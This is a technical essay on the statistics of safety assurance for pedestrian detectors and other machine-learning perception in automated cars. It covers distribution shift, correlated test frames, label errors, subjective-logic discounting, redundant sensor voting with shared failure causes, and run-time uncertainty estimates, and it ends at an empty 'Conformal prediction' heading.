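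### The acceptance condition and the assurance gap

Burton and Herd's acceptance condition, P(G | A) ≥ AC, requires the guarantee G to hold often enough when the assumptions A are met. It weights each input by its probability in service, whereas a test usually weights all samples equally. The test also checks a measurable property, such as placing a pedestrian to within 20 centimetres, instead of the guarantee itself. The resulting assurance gap can look harmless as a difference in success rates. If the measured rate is 99.5% and the true rate is 98.5%, the gap is one percentage point, but the car fails three times as often as the developer thinks.

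Both the measured and the true rate ignore inputs that violate the assumptions. If A requires a clean lens, a pedestrian missed through a dirty lens counts in neither. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, bring these cases back in with the law of total probability:

P(G) = P(A) × P(G | A) + P(not A) × P(G | not A)

Suppose the lens is clean in 99% of encounters, and the detector finds 99.5% of pedestrians when it is clean. When the lens is dirty, the car stays safe 60% of the time, for instance because it detects the dirt and stops. The overall failure rate is then 0.9%, compared with 0.5% for a clean lens alone. Besides test results, a safety case therefore needs evidence about how often assumptions such as a clean lens fail, and what the car does when they fail.

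### What a confidence interval covers

Dow's four levels of uncertainty show how much of the assurance gap statistics can close. The table applies them to a pedestrian detector.

| Level | What is uncertain | Example | Does a confidence interval cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The outcome of a chance process | Whether the detector finds the next pedestrian | Yes, as variance |
| 2 | The estimate, given the evidence | How far the measured miss rate is from the true rate in the tested conditions | Yes |
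| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and valid | Whether the tests include enough wet nights | No |
| 4 | Whether anyone understands the structure of the problem | What counts as a pedestrian, and what makes the detector fail | No |

The usual formula for an interval assumes that the samples are independent draws from the conditions of use. Levels 3 and 4, which the interval doesn't cover, concern whether that assumption holds. If it doesn't, even the level 2 figure is wrong.

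Burton and Herd grade the uncertainty at each level by how much information is available. They call it mild when there is enough for a precise judgement, severe when there is enough only for a partial one, and ignorance when there is too little for any. They want the uncertainty to be mild at all four levels. For a neural network that recognises pedestrians, they expect at least severe uncertainty at level 4, because engineers can describe pedestrians only in words and may overlook a characteristic that matters. Ten times as many test images would not provide a definition of a pedestrian. One of their remedies is to change the requirement so that the detector must find every obstacle, human or not, and the developer no longer needs that definition.

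### Wet nights are rarer in the tests than in service

Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, attribute a learned model's errors to the combination of insufficiencies in the model, which come from epistemic uncertainty, and inputs that expose them, whose occurrence is aleatoric. If these inputs occur more often in service than in testing, the failure rate will be higher in service, even if the model hasn't changed.

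Consider a detector with a failure probability per scenario of 0.0001 in ordinary conditions and 0.01 on wet nights. Wet nights make up 5% of the tests but 20% of service, so the two overall rates are:

Tests: 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000595

Service: 0.80 × 0.0001 + 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.00208

The failure rate in service is about 3.5 times the rate in testing. In 100,000 tests, the developer would see about 60 failures and calculate a 95% confidence interval of 0.00046 to 0.00077. A million tests would narrow the interval to roughly 0.00055 to 0.00065, which would look more convincing but still exclude the rate in service.

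A developer who recorded the weather and time of each test can correct the estimate by weighting wet nights by their share of service. The corrected interval is about 0.0015 to 0.0026, more than three times as wide as the original, because 96% of the failures in service happen on wet nights but only 5,000 of the 100,000 tests were run in those conditions. The developer also needs to know that wet nights make up 20% of service. If their share could be anywhere from 15% to 25%, the failure rate could be anywhere from 0.0016 to 0.0026 before any allowance for chance.

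*CUBICS* (2026) proposes a framework that makes this correction part of the safety case. It responds to Bayesian methods that use one global failure probability and treat failures as independent. CUBICS divides the ODD into situations and estimates each component's performance in each one. It combines these estimates with beliefs about how often the situations occur to calculate the component's overall risk. Field data can update both the estimates and the beliefs.

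The correction can still be wrong if the list of situations is too coarse or incomplete. "Wet night" covers both drizzle under street lamps and a downpour on an unlit road, and the proportions of these may differ between tests and service. A situation that nobody tested is worse. The test results can't rule out that the detector always fails in it, and if it does, a situation that makes up 0.5% of service adds 0.005 to the failure rate, more than twice the corrected estimate.

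Test data can also resemble the training data too closely. Neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical, so splitting them at random between training and testing puts near-duplicates of training frames in the test set. If 30% of the test frames have a near-duplicate in the training data, and the detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians in those frames and 1% in the rest, the measured miss rate is 0.73% instead of 1%. Assigning each drive entirely to training or testing prevents this, but the two datasets can still share omissions. Burton called this problem the "specification paradox" in a 2023 talk on *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*. Developers use machine learning because they can't specify the behaviour they want, yet they have to specify the conditions in which the system is safe, and they often check it with data from the same distribution they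 trained it on.

### 10,000 frames can be worth 198

Engineers often count frames, because a camera produces so many of them. Frames from the same drive share the weather, the streets and the dirt on the lens, so a detector that fails in one frame is more likely to fail in the others. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two frames from the same drive, and let each drive contribute m frames. Then n frames give as much information about the average failure rate as this many independent ones:

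n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 100 frames from each of 100 drives and a correlation of 0.5 between frames from the same drive, the effective sample size is 10,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 198. The table compares other ways to collect frames, assuming the same correlation.

| Drives | Frames per drive | Total frames | Equivalent independent frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 198 |
| 100 | 200 | 20,000 | 199 |
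| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 392 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 1,818 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Taking twice as many frames from the same drives adds one to the equivalent number of independent frames. At this correlation, 100 drives can never be equivalent to more than 200 independent frames, however fast the camera records.

Correlation between frames makes the measured failure rate much less certain than the usual formula indicates, although it doesn't raise or lower the rate on average. If the detector misses the pedestrian in 2% of 10,000 frames, the formula for independent samples gives an interval of 1.7% to 2.3%. If those frames are equivalent to only 198 independent ones, the interval is roughly 0.5% to 5%. For a test without any misses, the 3/p rule gives an upper limit of 0.03% if the 10,000 frames are independent and 1.5% if they are equivalent to 198.

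A developer can estimate ρ from how failures cluster within drives, but not from a test with no failures. In that case, the developer has to take ρ from another test or count each drive as a single sample. Counted this way, 100 drives without a miss give an upper limit of about 3% on the chance that a drive contains at least one miss. This limit is too low if the drives are related. If the same car made all 100 drives with the same slightly crooked camera, they provide very little evidence of how the detector works on a car whose camera is straight.

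### Wrong labels and imperfect reference sensors

A detector's recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Testers measure it by comparing the detector's output with ground truth, the record of what was there. This record usually comes from people labelling the images or from a more accurate reference sensor, and both introduce errors.

Labelling errors can make a detector's measured recall too low or too high. Suppose the ground truth lists 40,000 pedestrians and the detector finds 39,800 of them, a measured recall of 99.5%. If labellers marked 120 litter bins and posters as pedestrians, and the detector ignored them all, 120 of the 200 apparent misses are not misses. The true recall is 39,800 out of 39,880, or 99.8%. But labellers can also overlook pedestrians, especially those in dark clothes at dusk, whom the detector is likely to miss as well. If the labellers and the detector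 instead overlooked the same 120 pedestrians, the true recall is 39,800 out of 40,120, or 99.2%.

Both cases involve three label errors per 1,000 pedestrians, yet the true miss rate is 0.2% in one and 0.8% in the other. A developer who knows only how many labels are wrong therefore doesn't know whether to adjust the recall up or down. Checking only the 200 apparent misses finds the mislabelled bins but none of the overlooked pedestrians, so the correction can only make the detector look better. Burton and Herd add that labelling errors may affect some classes of input far more than others, so the error rate can be acceptable on average but too high for wheelchair users, for example.

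The label error rate is also an estimate. If a reviewer checks 1,000 labels and finds three wrong, the 95% interval runs from about 0.06% to 0.87%. For 40,000 labels, that is about 25 to 350 errors, and the upper figure exceeds the total number of apparent misses. Labels need to be more accurate as the detector improves.

When the requirement concerns distance, errors in the reference sensor matter in a similar way. If a detector's position errors have a standard deviation of 8 centimetres and the reference sensor's independent errors have a standard deviation of 6 centimetres, the difference between the two measurements has a standard deviation of √(8² + 6²) = 10 centimetres. The detector is wrong by more than 20 centimetres in 1.2% of cases, but the measured failure rate is 4.6% because the reference sensor's errors are counted against the detector.

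A test understates the failure rate if the detector and the reference are wrong in the same direction. Suppose that a lidar with a bias of 15 centimetres supplied the distances for both training and testing. The network learns to reproduce the bias, which then cancels out when its output is compared with the reference. If the remaining error has a standard deviation of 8 centimetres, the test shows 1.2% of positions outside the tolerance, but the true figure is about 27%. Only an independent measurement, such as a surveyed position, would reveal the difference.

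### A calculus for doubtful evidence

Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, try to include such doubts in the measured figure. They use subjective logic, in which an opinion about a claim divides one unit of belief into three parts: belief b that the claim is true, disbelief d and uncommitted uncertainty u. With r observations for the claim and s against it,

b = r / (r + s + W)

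d = s / (r + s + W)

u = W / (r + s + W)

The constant W is usually 2 for a yes-or-no claim. Uncertainty is total with no observations and shrinks as they accumulate. The base rate a, usually 0.5, is the share of the uncertainty counted in favour of the claim, so the expected value is b + a × u. Each opinion corresponds to a probability distribution, from which an analyst can calculate an interval.

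An analyst who doesn't fully trust the evidence discounts it by multiplying both belief b and disbelief d by t, the belief that the source is trustworthy. The amount removed from b and d is added to the uncertainty. Further discounts work the same way, so doubts can accumulate along a chain.

Herd and Burton trained a network on a public set of German traffic signs. It recognised 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of 98%. After allowing for the number of signs, they report a lower limit of 95.6%. They then lower the limit to 94% to account for poor calibration, a mismatch between the network's stated probabilities and how often it is right. Finally, they discount for gaps in the data, using the share of combinations of conditions in the operational design domain (weather, road surface, time of day and so on) that the test set covers. The lower limit falls to about 91% if the test set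 covers 99% of these combinations, and to 70% if it covers 90%.

Herd and Burton label their intervals 95%, but their formulas give these limits at 99%. For the calibration step they use an uncertainty of 0.0002, but their formula gives 2/482, or about 0.004. The two mistakes happen to cancel, so the corrected lower limit at 95% is still about 94%.

A more basic objection to the calibration step is that the tester has already counted the misclassified signs. Herd and Burton reason that poor calibration may lead to misclassifications and so bias the recall, but the network missed ten signs whatever probabilities it attached to its answers. Doubts about the labels are a better reason for a discount, because wrong labels could make that count wrong.

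The same formulas apply to the detector that found 39,800 of 40,000 pedestrians. The required recall is at least 98%. In the label check, 997 labels were correct and three were wrong, so the belief that a label is trustworthy is 997/1,002, or 0.995. Suppose also that an expert has compared the test conditions with those in service and assigns a trust of 0.99 to their similarity.

| Evidence included | Expected recall | 95% interval |
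|---|---|---|
| Test results | 99.50% | 99.4–99.6% |
| Test results and label check | 99.25% | 98.2–99.8% |
| Test results, label check and expert's judgement | 98.76% | 96.3–99.9% |

On the test results alone, the detector easily meets the requirement. After both discounts, the expected recall is still above 98%, but the interval extends well below 98%, so the developer can't claim with 95% confidence that the detector meets the requirement. The final interval is as wide as one from about 131 tests. More testing would hardly narrow it, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the two discounts.

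The most visible expert judgement is the figure of 0.99, which no measurement supports. The expert also chooses which doubts to include, and treats the doubts about labels and conditions as separate even though people may mislabel most often on wet nights. The choice of base rate also affects the result. With a = 0.5, doubt moves every result towards 50%, whereas a base rate of 0.9 would give an expected recall of 99.4% instead of 98.76%. But the litter bins and the overlooked pedestrians show that real label errors can move recall in either direction.

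*Quantifying Dataset Trustworthiness from Labeling Bias Using Subjective Logic*, by Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues, describes a way to base trust in labels on the answers of several annotators. It converts these answers into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, so that both the number of annotators and their disagreements count. Annotators can still agree on a wrong label, for example when they all overlook the same dark figure.

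### When the detector or its surroundings change

These calculations assume a fixed detector and a fixed operational profile, but both soon change. Suppose that a new kind of electric scooter accounts for 0.1% of a fleet's scenarios in its first year and 1% in its third, and that the detector fails in 5% of them. In the first year, the scooters add 0.00005 to the failure rate, which is small compared with the 0.000595 measured in the tests. In the third year, they add 0.0005, nearly doubling the failure rate. Burton and Herd conclude that a safety case can lose credibility over time, even if the original tests contained no mistakes, because the assumptions behind it stop being true.

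The detector may change even before release. To fit a network onto the car's computer, engineers may remove some of its connections or calculate with fewer digits, and the smaller network can make different mistakes from the one they tested. Burton and Herd ask for evidence that performance measured in development also holds on the car's hardware.

Some test evidence may no longer apply after a system is updated. If an update changes only the route planner, and the detector produces identical outputs when engineers replay their recordings, the evidence about the detector still applies. A retrained network is harder to judge. In a test on 10,000 labelled pedestrians, the old version might miss 50 and the new one 40. These totals don't show that the new version finds 30 pedestrians the old one missed and misses 20 the old one found. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a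 split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 about one time in five. The 20 new misses may also be more dangerous than the 30 corrected ones, for example if they are all children. Burton and Herd ask developers to show that improving one property doesn't make another unacceptably worse.

Frequent updates also limit the evidence available for any one version. A thousand cars that each drive 100 miles a day cover three million miles in a month. If the developer replaces the network every month, and each version completes its three million miles without a failure, the developer can conclude only that each version's failure rate is probably below one per million miles. Combining results from different months requires an argument that the versions are alike in the ways that affect the failure rate.

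Reusing one test set causes a less obvious error. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions on the same 10,000 pedestrians and releases the one with the fewest misses. If every version really misses 1%, and their errors are unrelated, the released version will show a miss rate of about 0.8% on average, by luck. It would miss about 1% on a fresh test set.

With online learning, the network adjusts its parameters during service, so after a week the cars may no longer be running the version that the engineers tested. The cars also diverge from one another. If 1,000 identical cars each drive 10,000 miles without a failure, the fleet has ten million miles of evidence about one detector, but if each car has learned separately, there are only 10,000 miles of evidence about each of 1,000 detectors. Learning can also reinforce mistakes. If a car uses its own outputs as labels, it learns to treat every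 pedestrian it misses as empty road. A developer can avoid most of these problems by collecting the data in service but training centrally, then testing the result and releasing it as an ordinary update.

Monitoring the fleet restores some of the lost evidence. The operational profile is the quickest part to measure, because finding out how often the cars drive on wet nights requires no labels. A random sample of 1,000 scenarios is enough to measure a share of 20% to within about 2.5 percentage points. With that share and the failure rates from testing, the developer can recalculate the overall failure rate, provided the rates within each situation haven't changed.

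Monitoring can also reveal a higher failure rate directly. 10,000 scenarios would contain about six failures at the rate measured in the tests and about 21 at the rate in service. An alarm that sounds at 12 or more failures would miss the increase about 1% of the time, and would sound falsely about 2% of the time if the rate had not changed.

These figures are valid only if someone notices every failure. If a car first detects a pedestrian 20 metres away, software can trace the person back through earlier frames to check whether the detection was late. If the car never detects the pedestrian, there may be nothing to trace, and the fleet's records will then omit complete misses, which matter more than late detections. *CUBICS* mentions running a component in shadow mode, where it processes real sensor data but doesn't control the car. The developer can then gather evidence on a new version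 without exposing anyone to its errors, but a person or a better sensor still has to establish what was there.

When monitoring contradicts the safety case, Burton and Herd say the developer should restrict the operating conditions or withdraw the system until a new argument is ready. If monitoring confirms the assumptions, the developer may be able to relax restrictions, but only after re-evaluating the argument. In both cases, the developer gets the evidence after the public has been exposed to the risk.

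### Are the corrections as uncertain as the results?

One objection to quantifying doubt is that it replaces one questionable number with several. Burton and Herd partly concede this, writing that quantitative methods need reliable confidence values for the elements of an argument, and that these values are themselves subjective and uncertain. An analyst who assigns confidence to the 0.99 would need to assign confidence to that confidence, and so on without end. Herd and Burton also say that further empirical work must show how well their distributions capture the actual statistical uncertainty.

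The pedestrian example shows how serious the problem is. The next table changes only the expert's trust in the test conditions.

| Expert's trust | Expected recall | Lower limit of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 99.2% | 98.0% |
| 0.99 | 98.8% | 96.3% |
| 0.95 | 96.8% | 89.2% |

Few experts could explain why they chose 0.99 rather than 0.95, yet the choice moves the lower limit by seven percentage points, while the sampling error of all 40,000 tests is less than a tenth of a point. It is correct to object that calling the result a 95% interval overstates its precision.

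Discounting also penalises developers who admit their doubts. If a safety case for the same detector lists ten separate doubts, each with a trust of 0.99, the expected recall falls to about 94.8%. A careless developer who thought of only one of them would report 99.0%, so an assessor who compares safety cases by their final scores would favour that developer.

One alternative is to count doubts without turning them into probabilities. Herd and Burton describe a method by Goodenough and co-workers that measures confidence in a claim by how many of the identified objections have been eliminated. Three out of five isn't a 60% probability, and it can't be combined with a measured recall. This avoids false precision, but it gives trivial and fatal objections equal weight and can't show whether the detector still meets a target of 98%.

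A developer who reports 99.5% with an interval of 99.4% to 99.6%, and leaves out any doubts about the labels and the test conditions, has in effect set the trust in them to exactly 1, which is harder to defend than 0.99. Herd and colleagues note that the level of risk a safety argument has addressed is often unclear and depends on expert judgement. If that judgement is written down as a number, an assessor can at least challenge it.

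Engineers can also estimate some of the corrections from data, using fleet records for the share of wet nights, repeated failures for the correlation within drives, and an independent check for the label error rate. These estimates are uncertain too, but more data makes them more precise. Checking 10,000 labels instead of 1,000, for instance, would narrow the interval for an error rate of 0.3% from 0.06–0.87% to about 0.2–0.4%. The expert's 0.99, by contrast, is not calculated from a sample. A developer can disclose this uncertainty by reporting the result for the whole range of values that the expert finds plausible. For this detector, the lower limit reaches the required 98% only if the expert's trust is at least about 0.999.

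## Can redundant sensors or run-time uncertainty estimates reduce the testing needed?

Under the 3/p rule, a developer needs about three million encounters without a miss to show that a car misses fewer than one pedestrian in a million, and more if some labels are doubtful or the test conditions are unrepresentative. Developers try to manage with far fewer by giving the car several sensor channels, so that one can catch what another misses, or by having the software estimate its uncertainty about each image, so that the car can slow down when the estimate is high. Both methods can make a car much safer. How much testing they save depends on how often the other channels or the uncertainty estimate fail at the same moment as the detector.

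### Two votes out of three

Suppose a car has a camera, a lidar and a radar, each with its own network, and brakes if at least two of the three channels detect a pedestrian. Engineers call this two-out-of-three voting. If each channel misses a pedestrian with probability p, and the misses are independent, the car fails to brake when exactly two channels miss (in any of three pairs) or all three do:

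3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

With p = 0.001, this is about 3 in a million. The table compares other rules, assuming that each channel also reports a non-existent pedestrian in 1 in 1,000 empty scenes.

| The car brakes if a pedestrian is detected by | Misses per million pedestrians | Needless braking per million empty scenes |
|---|---|---|
| The only channel | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Either of two channels | 1 | 2,000 |
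| Both of two channels | 2,000 | 1 |
| At least two of three channels | 3 | 3 |

The testing needed also falls. About 3,000 trials without a miss support the claim that one channel misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and the same encounters can be used to test all three channels. Establishing all three claims together with 95% confidence takes about 4,100 trials. Testing the whole system directly to 3 misses in a million would take a million trials without a miss.

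Now suppose that 1% of each channel's misses have a cause that makes all three channels miss together. These shared misses occur with probability 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001. The remaining misses are independent and add 3 × 0.00099², or about 0.000003, which brings the total to about 0.000013, more than four times the original figure. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model, where beta is the shared fraction. Extra channels wouldn't bring the total below 0.00001 if they shared the same cause.

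Two models with the same correlation between channels can also give different failure rates. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to reduce road testing and describes two models that Berk and co-workers used for redundant sensors, a binomial model for independent errors and a beta-binomial model for dependent errors. In the beta-factor example, any two channels have a correlation of about 0.01, and the system fails 13 times per million. A beta-binomial model with the same correlation gives 33 failures per million, because most of its shared misses affect two channels rather than all three, and two misses are enough to make the vote fail.

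### Where the factor of 100 comes from

Werling and colleagues claim that redundancy reduced the data needed by a factor of 100 in an illustrative example from their framework for BMW's traffic-jam system. They imagine 1,000 representative encounters with pedestrians, in which the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 people. They estimate each sensor's failure probability as

(failures + 1) / (trials + 2)

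This is the average of a Bayesian distribution that starts with every failure probability equally plausible. The estimates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. For unequal channels, the voting formula becomes

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

and the result is 0.000011. Someone who tested the whole system as a black box would need about 91,000 clean encounters to reach the same estimate. Werling and colleagues round this to 100,000, which is 100 times as many as the 1,000 they used.

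Redundancy reduces testing more as the target becomes stricter. In another example, a vehicle partly blocks the lane, and the system may fail in at most 5 of 10 million such encounters. A direct test would take about 2 million clean trials. By the same method, three equal, independent channels would need about 2,450 each, roughly 800 times fewer. But if the channels miss 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 trials, the voting system's estimated failure rate is again 11 in a million, 22 times the limit. The paper prints the three channel estimates here ten times too small, and with those figures the voting system would seem to meet the limit.

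The claim depends mostly on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. If no two sensors missed the same pedestrian in 1,000 encounters, the 3/p rule only rules out a joint miss rate above 0.003, which is about 270 times the estimate of 0.000011. The calculation also assumes that the engineers' uncertainty about one channel's failure rate is independent of their uncertainty about the others. If one unknown failure rate applied to all three, the engineers would have to average p² over their uncertainty instead of squaring the average of p, which roughly doubles the result after a run of clean trials.

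For a first analysis only, Werling and colleagues assume independence because the three sensors work on different physical principles. They then give examples where this assumption fails. Radar and lidar software can both have difficulty separating a stationary object from the background. Rain shortens the distance at which the car detects an obstacle and lengthens the braking distance.

To limit dependence between the channels, Werling and colleagues train them on separately collected data and check the training tools for errors. They estimate performance separately for each hazardous scenario, and keep even a weak influence in the model if it affects several channels. They calculate how these influences affect the estimated risk with a Bayesian network, which maps which variables influence which others and gives each a probability distribution. Where engineers can identify a shared cause,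 they split the data by that cause and estimate the failure probabilities for each part. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that using different sensor principles can't entirely eliminate shared influences, and that the strength of the dependence is hard to estimate because failures are rare.

### Fog, training data and other shared causes

Fog is a shared cause in the surroundings. Suppose that 1% of encounters happen in fog, where the camera and the lidar each miss 5% of pedestrians, while the radar misses 0.1% in all weather. In clear weather the camera and the lidar each miss about 0.05%, so every channel still averages about 1 miss in 1,000. Even if the misses are independent within each kind of weather, the car fails to brake for about 27 pedestrians in a million, nine times as many as the simple formula predicts. About 95% of these failures happen in fog, where the two impaired channels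 can outvote the radar.

Once engineers suspect that fog affects the sensors, they can measure its effect with little testing. In 1,000 staged encounters in fog, they would expect about 50 misses from the camera, 50 from the lidar and two or three joint failures. They can then exclude fog from the ODD if the car can recognise it. In Werling and colleagues' example, the car monitors for extreme weather and, when it detects it, hands control to the driver or performs an emergency manoeuvre.

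Common training data can cause the models to fail together. Suppose none of the three training sets contains a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, and all three networks miss such people. If these pedestrians make up 1 in 100,000 encounters, they add 10 failures per million encounters, as many as the shared misses in the beta-factor example. Yet 3,000 representative trials would have only a 3% chance of including one. Collecting the three sets separately doesn't help if all the drives are on streets where people rarely push bicycles.

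In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) measured how often two networks make mistakes on the same images. They trained pairs of small networks on handwritten letters. When both networks used the same training images, their errors had a correlation of 0.71, and changing the architecture or the random starting values made practically no difference. Training them on separate images lowered the correlation to about 0.58. Each network was then wrong on about 10% of the letters. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 1%, but these correlations imply about 6.5%. On small colour photographs, the correlations were between 0.65 and 0.74.

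The errors coincided most when the networks were confident. Even for networks with separate training images and different architectures, the correlation was practically 1 among the most confident quarter of letters, compared with 0.27 among the least confident eighth. Wrong labels may explain some of this, since two good networks will both appear to fail on a mislabelled letter. Training the networks to avoid shared errors could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. Giving them views of a three-dimensional digit from different directions, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more effectively, though not enough to achieve the full saving in test data. Gottschalk and colleagues say that these toy experiments don't directly apply to cameras, lidar and radar, whose physical differences are much greater.

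A shared cause can also affect how the car combines its sensors' measurements. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that a calibration fault can shift these measurements relative to one another while each sensor still appears to work normally. The paper also warns that software designed to detect single faults may miss combined faults, in which an external disturbance coincides with wear or misalignment.

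Sensors also seldom duplicate one another fully. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) therefore recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers, not by the number of sensors. If a dark road makes the camera useless, two-out-of-three voting requires both remaining channels to detect the pedestrian. At least one of them misses the pedestrian in 2 encounters per 1,000, almost 700 times the failure rate with three working channels. If the camera is useless in 1% of encounters, this adds 20 failures per million encounters.

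### What it costs to show independence

To rule out shared misses more frequent than one in a million, a developer needs about three million joint trials, in which all the channels face the same pedestrian and no two of them miss. Those trials would also show directly that the voting system fails less than once in a million, so calculating its failure rate from tests of separate channels would save no testing.

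Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same conclusion through the correlation ρ. For two channels with the same small miss probability p, the chance that both miss is

p² + ρ p(1 − p) ≈ p² + ρp

If two sensors each miss with probability 0.001, even a correlation of 0.01 between their misses makes joint misses 11 times as frequent as they would be if the sensors failed independently. A joint miss rate of about one in a million requires a correlation no larger than roughly 0.001, and showing that with 95% confidence takes about 2.7 million samples.

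They also estimate how many labelled frames are needed to show that a car's perception causes fewer deaths than human drivers. Their most favourable case needs 1.5 trillion frames without redundancy and 52 million with two independent channels. With a correlation of 0.01 between the channels, it needs 37 billion, and they doubt that even this is feasible.

Engineers can get some evidence from ordinary driving without labelling the data, because the log shows a disagreement if the camera misses a person whom the lidar and radar detect. Fleet data can therefore help them estimate how often a single channel fails, but not how often all three miss the same person.

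Betschinske and colleagues still rate redundancy as a quantifiable way to reduce testing, as long as engineers can examine the system's internals and account for dependencies. They say it usually applies only to parts of a function, because a completely independent second channel for something as complex as emergency braking is seldom economical. None of the methods they reviewed could fully replace road testing.

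*Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, a 2024 paper, proposes using different channels one at a time. Its hypothesis is that when one channel has a problem, another usually doesn't, so the car can switch to the better one. The car therefore needs a way to tell during the drive which channel is unreliable.

### Estimating uncertainty during the drive

One way to estimate uncertainty at run time is to run a deep ensemble of networks on each image and measure how much they disagree. According to Feng and colleagues, five networks are usually enough, but they take five times as much computing and memory as one.

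Dropout sampling, also called Monte Carlo dropout, needs only one network. During training, the software randomly switches off some of the network's connections at each step. In service, it keeps doing this while running each image through the network repeatedly, and uses the spread of the answers to estimate uncertainty. Feng and colleagues say 10 to 50 runs are typical, which they consider too slow for systems that must react in real time. At 30 images a second, 20 runs per image would require 600 runs a second.

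An ensemble can have a shared cause of failure too. The deep ensemble in the *GroupEnsemble* (2026) comparison consists of five detectors that share one pretrained encoder, the part of the network that turns the image into features. Their other parts start from different random values. If the encoder doesn't distinguish a dark coat from a dark hedge, all five detectors receive the same inadequate features and may agree on the wrong answer.

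Any method of estimating uncertainty needs a threshold. When the estimate exceeds it, the car can slow down, give more weight to another sensor or hand over to a driver. *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (Aravantinos and Schlicht, 2020) recommends treating the estimate as a fault detector. Engineers first list the faults that matter, such as a missed pedestrian or a car mistaken for a pedestrian. They then choose a threshold and measure the diagnostic coverage, which is the share of those faults that the estimate catches. With this approach, they need to check whether the threshold separates faults from correct answers, but not whether 0.3 is the correct uncertainty for an image.

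### The failure rate among accepted images

Let e be the network's overall error rate, c the share of errors that the threshold rejects, and r the share of all images that it rejects. The failure rate among accepted images is then

e(1 − c) / (1 − r)

Suppose a network classifies 10,000 images by whether a pedestrian is in the car's path and misclassifies 100 of them. The table shows how the result might change with the threshold.

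| Images rejected | Errors among accepted images | Failure rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.00% |
| 100 | 60 | 0.61% |
| 500 | 20 | 0.21% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.13% |

Rejecting 500 images at random would have left the failure rate at 1%. The uncertainty estimate is useful here because the 500 images rejected using it include 80 of the errors. Rejecting another 1,500 removes only ten more errors, since the network's confidence is high for most of the remaining ones. A risk-coverage curve plots the failure rate against the share of images accepted.

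A threshold on estimated uncertainty still needs testing. Suppose a network is wrong once in 1,000 images, and the developer wants at most about one accepted error per million images. The threshold must then catch 99.9% of the errors. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 errors, all of them caught, which requires about three million images. Redundant channels have the same problem, because an accepted error is a joint failure of the network and its uncertainty estimate. The developer can collect errors faster by staging difficult scenes, but an estimate that catches errors in staged fog may not catch those caused by an unfamiliar jacket.

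### Why good calibration isn't enough

Developers often check a network's calibration, the match between its stated probabilities and how often it is right. To calculate the expected calibration error, they sort the answers into groups by stated probability and average the gaps:

ECE = sum over the groups of (Nₜ / N) × |pₜ − fₜ|

Here N is the number of answers, Nₜ the number in group t, pₜ the stated probability and fₜ the share that were right.

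A network with a perfect calibration score can still be dangerously unreliable in some conditions. Suppose a network assigns 99% confidence to each of 10,000 answers, and 100 of them are wrong. Its calibration error is zero. But if 100 of the images show fog and the network is wrong about 40 of those, its error rate is 40% in fog and 0.6% elsewhere. The car accepts all the answers because they have the same confidence.

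Networks tend to be overconfident, which Aravantinos and Schlicht attribute to training labels that give the correct class a probability of 100%. A common remedy is to rescale the network's outputs by a constant. For a yes-or-no answer, this changes the probabilities but not how the images rank by confidence. It can therefore reduce the calibration error without any confidence threshold catching more errors at the same rejection rate.

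### Do the estimates react when conditions change?

Recent experiments give mixed results on whether uncertainty estimates rise when detectors fail. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) tested detectors on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and on COCO-O, which shows similar objects in six other styles. On pictures of tattoos, the usual accuracy score fell by about 76% for Faster R-CNN and by 69% for RT-DETRx. Faster R-CNN's average entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, rose from 0.796 to 1.569. Entropy changed little for RT-DETRx and another detector, YOLOv8x, even where their detection performance fell sharply.

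The same uncertainty method can therefore give a clear warning in one detector and almost none in another. But average entropy can rise without rising on the images with errors, so the average alone isn't enough to calculate the failure rate among accepted images. The results may also not apply to driving, since cars rarely have to recognise tattoos.

*Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested dropout sampling and deep ensembles with 3D object detectors on nuScenes, a dataset of city traffic. Both gave mainly overconfident estimates and were less accurate than methods that run the network once. One difficulty was matching boxes from different runs to the same object in crowded scenes. More runs increased computing time without improving the results.

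An uncertainty estimate may distinguish unfamiliar data from familiar data without showing which answers are wrong. *Severe Domain Shift in Skeleton-Based Action Recognition*, a 2026 paper on recognising human movements, tested networks trained on a standard dataset on recordings from real gyms. It scored each method of estimating uncertainty by the probability that a random gym recording received a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. An ensemble of three networks scored 0.98 and dropout sampling scored 0.81, where guessing would score 0.5. But with dropout sampling, accuracy in the gyms was below 1%, and the risk-coverage curve stayed flat at a failure rate of 100%, so rejecting the most uncertain answers did not make the remaining ones more reliable.

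The paper treats the flat curve as a failure of dropout sampling, but no uncertainty estimate could have done much better on the gym recordings alone. Almost none of the answers there were correct, so the right response was to reject nearly all of them. A threshold on the ensemble's disagreement could probably have done that while keeping most of the familiar recordings. A car in light fog has a harder task, because many of its detections are still correct and it has to tell them from the wrong ones.

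### Conformal prediction

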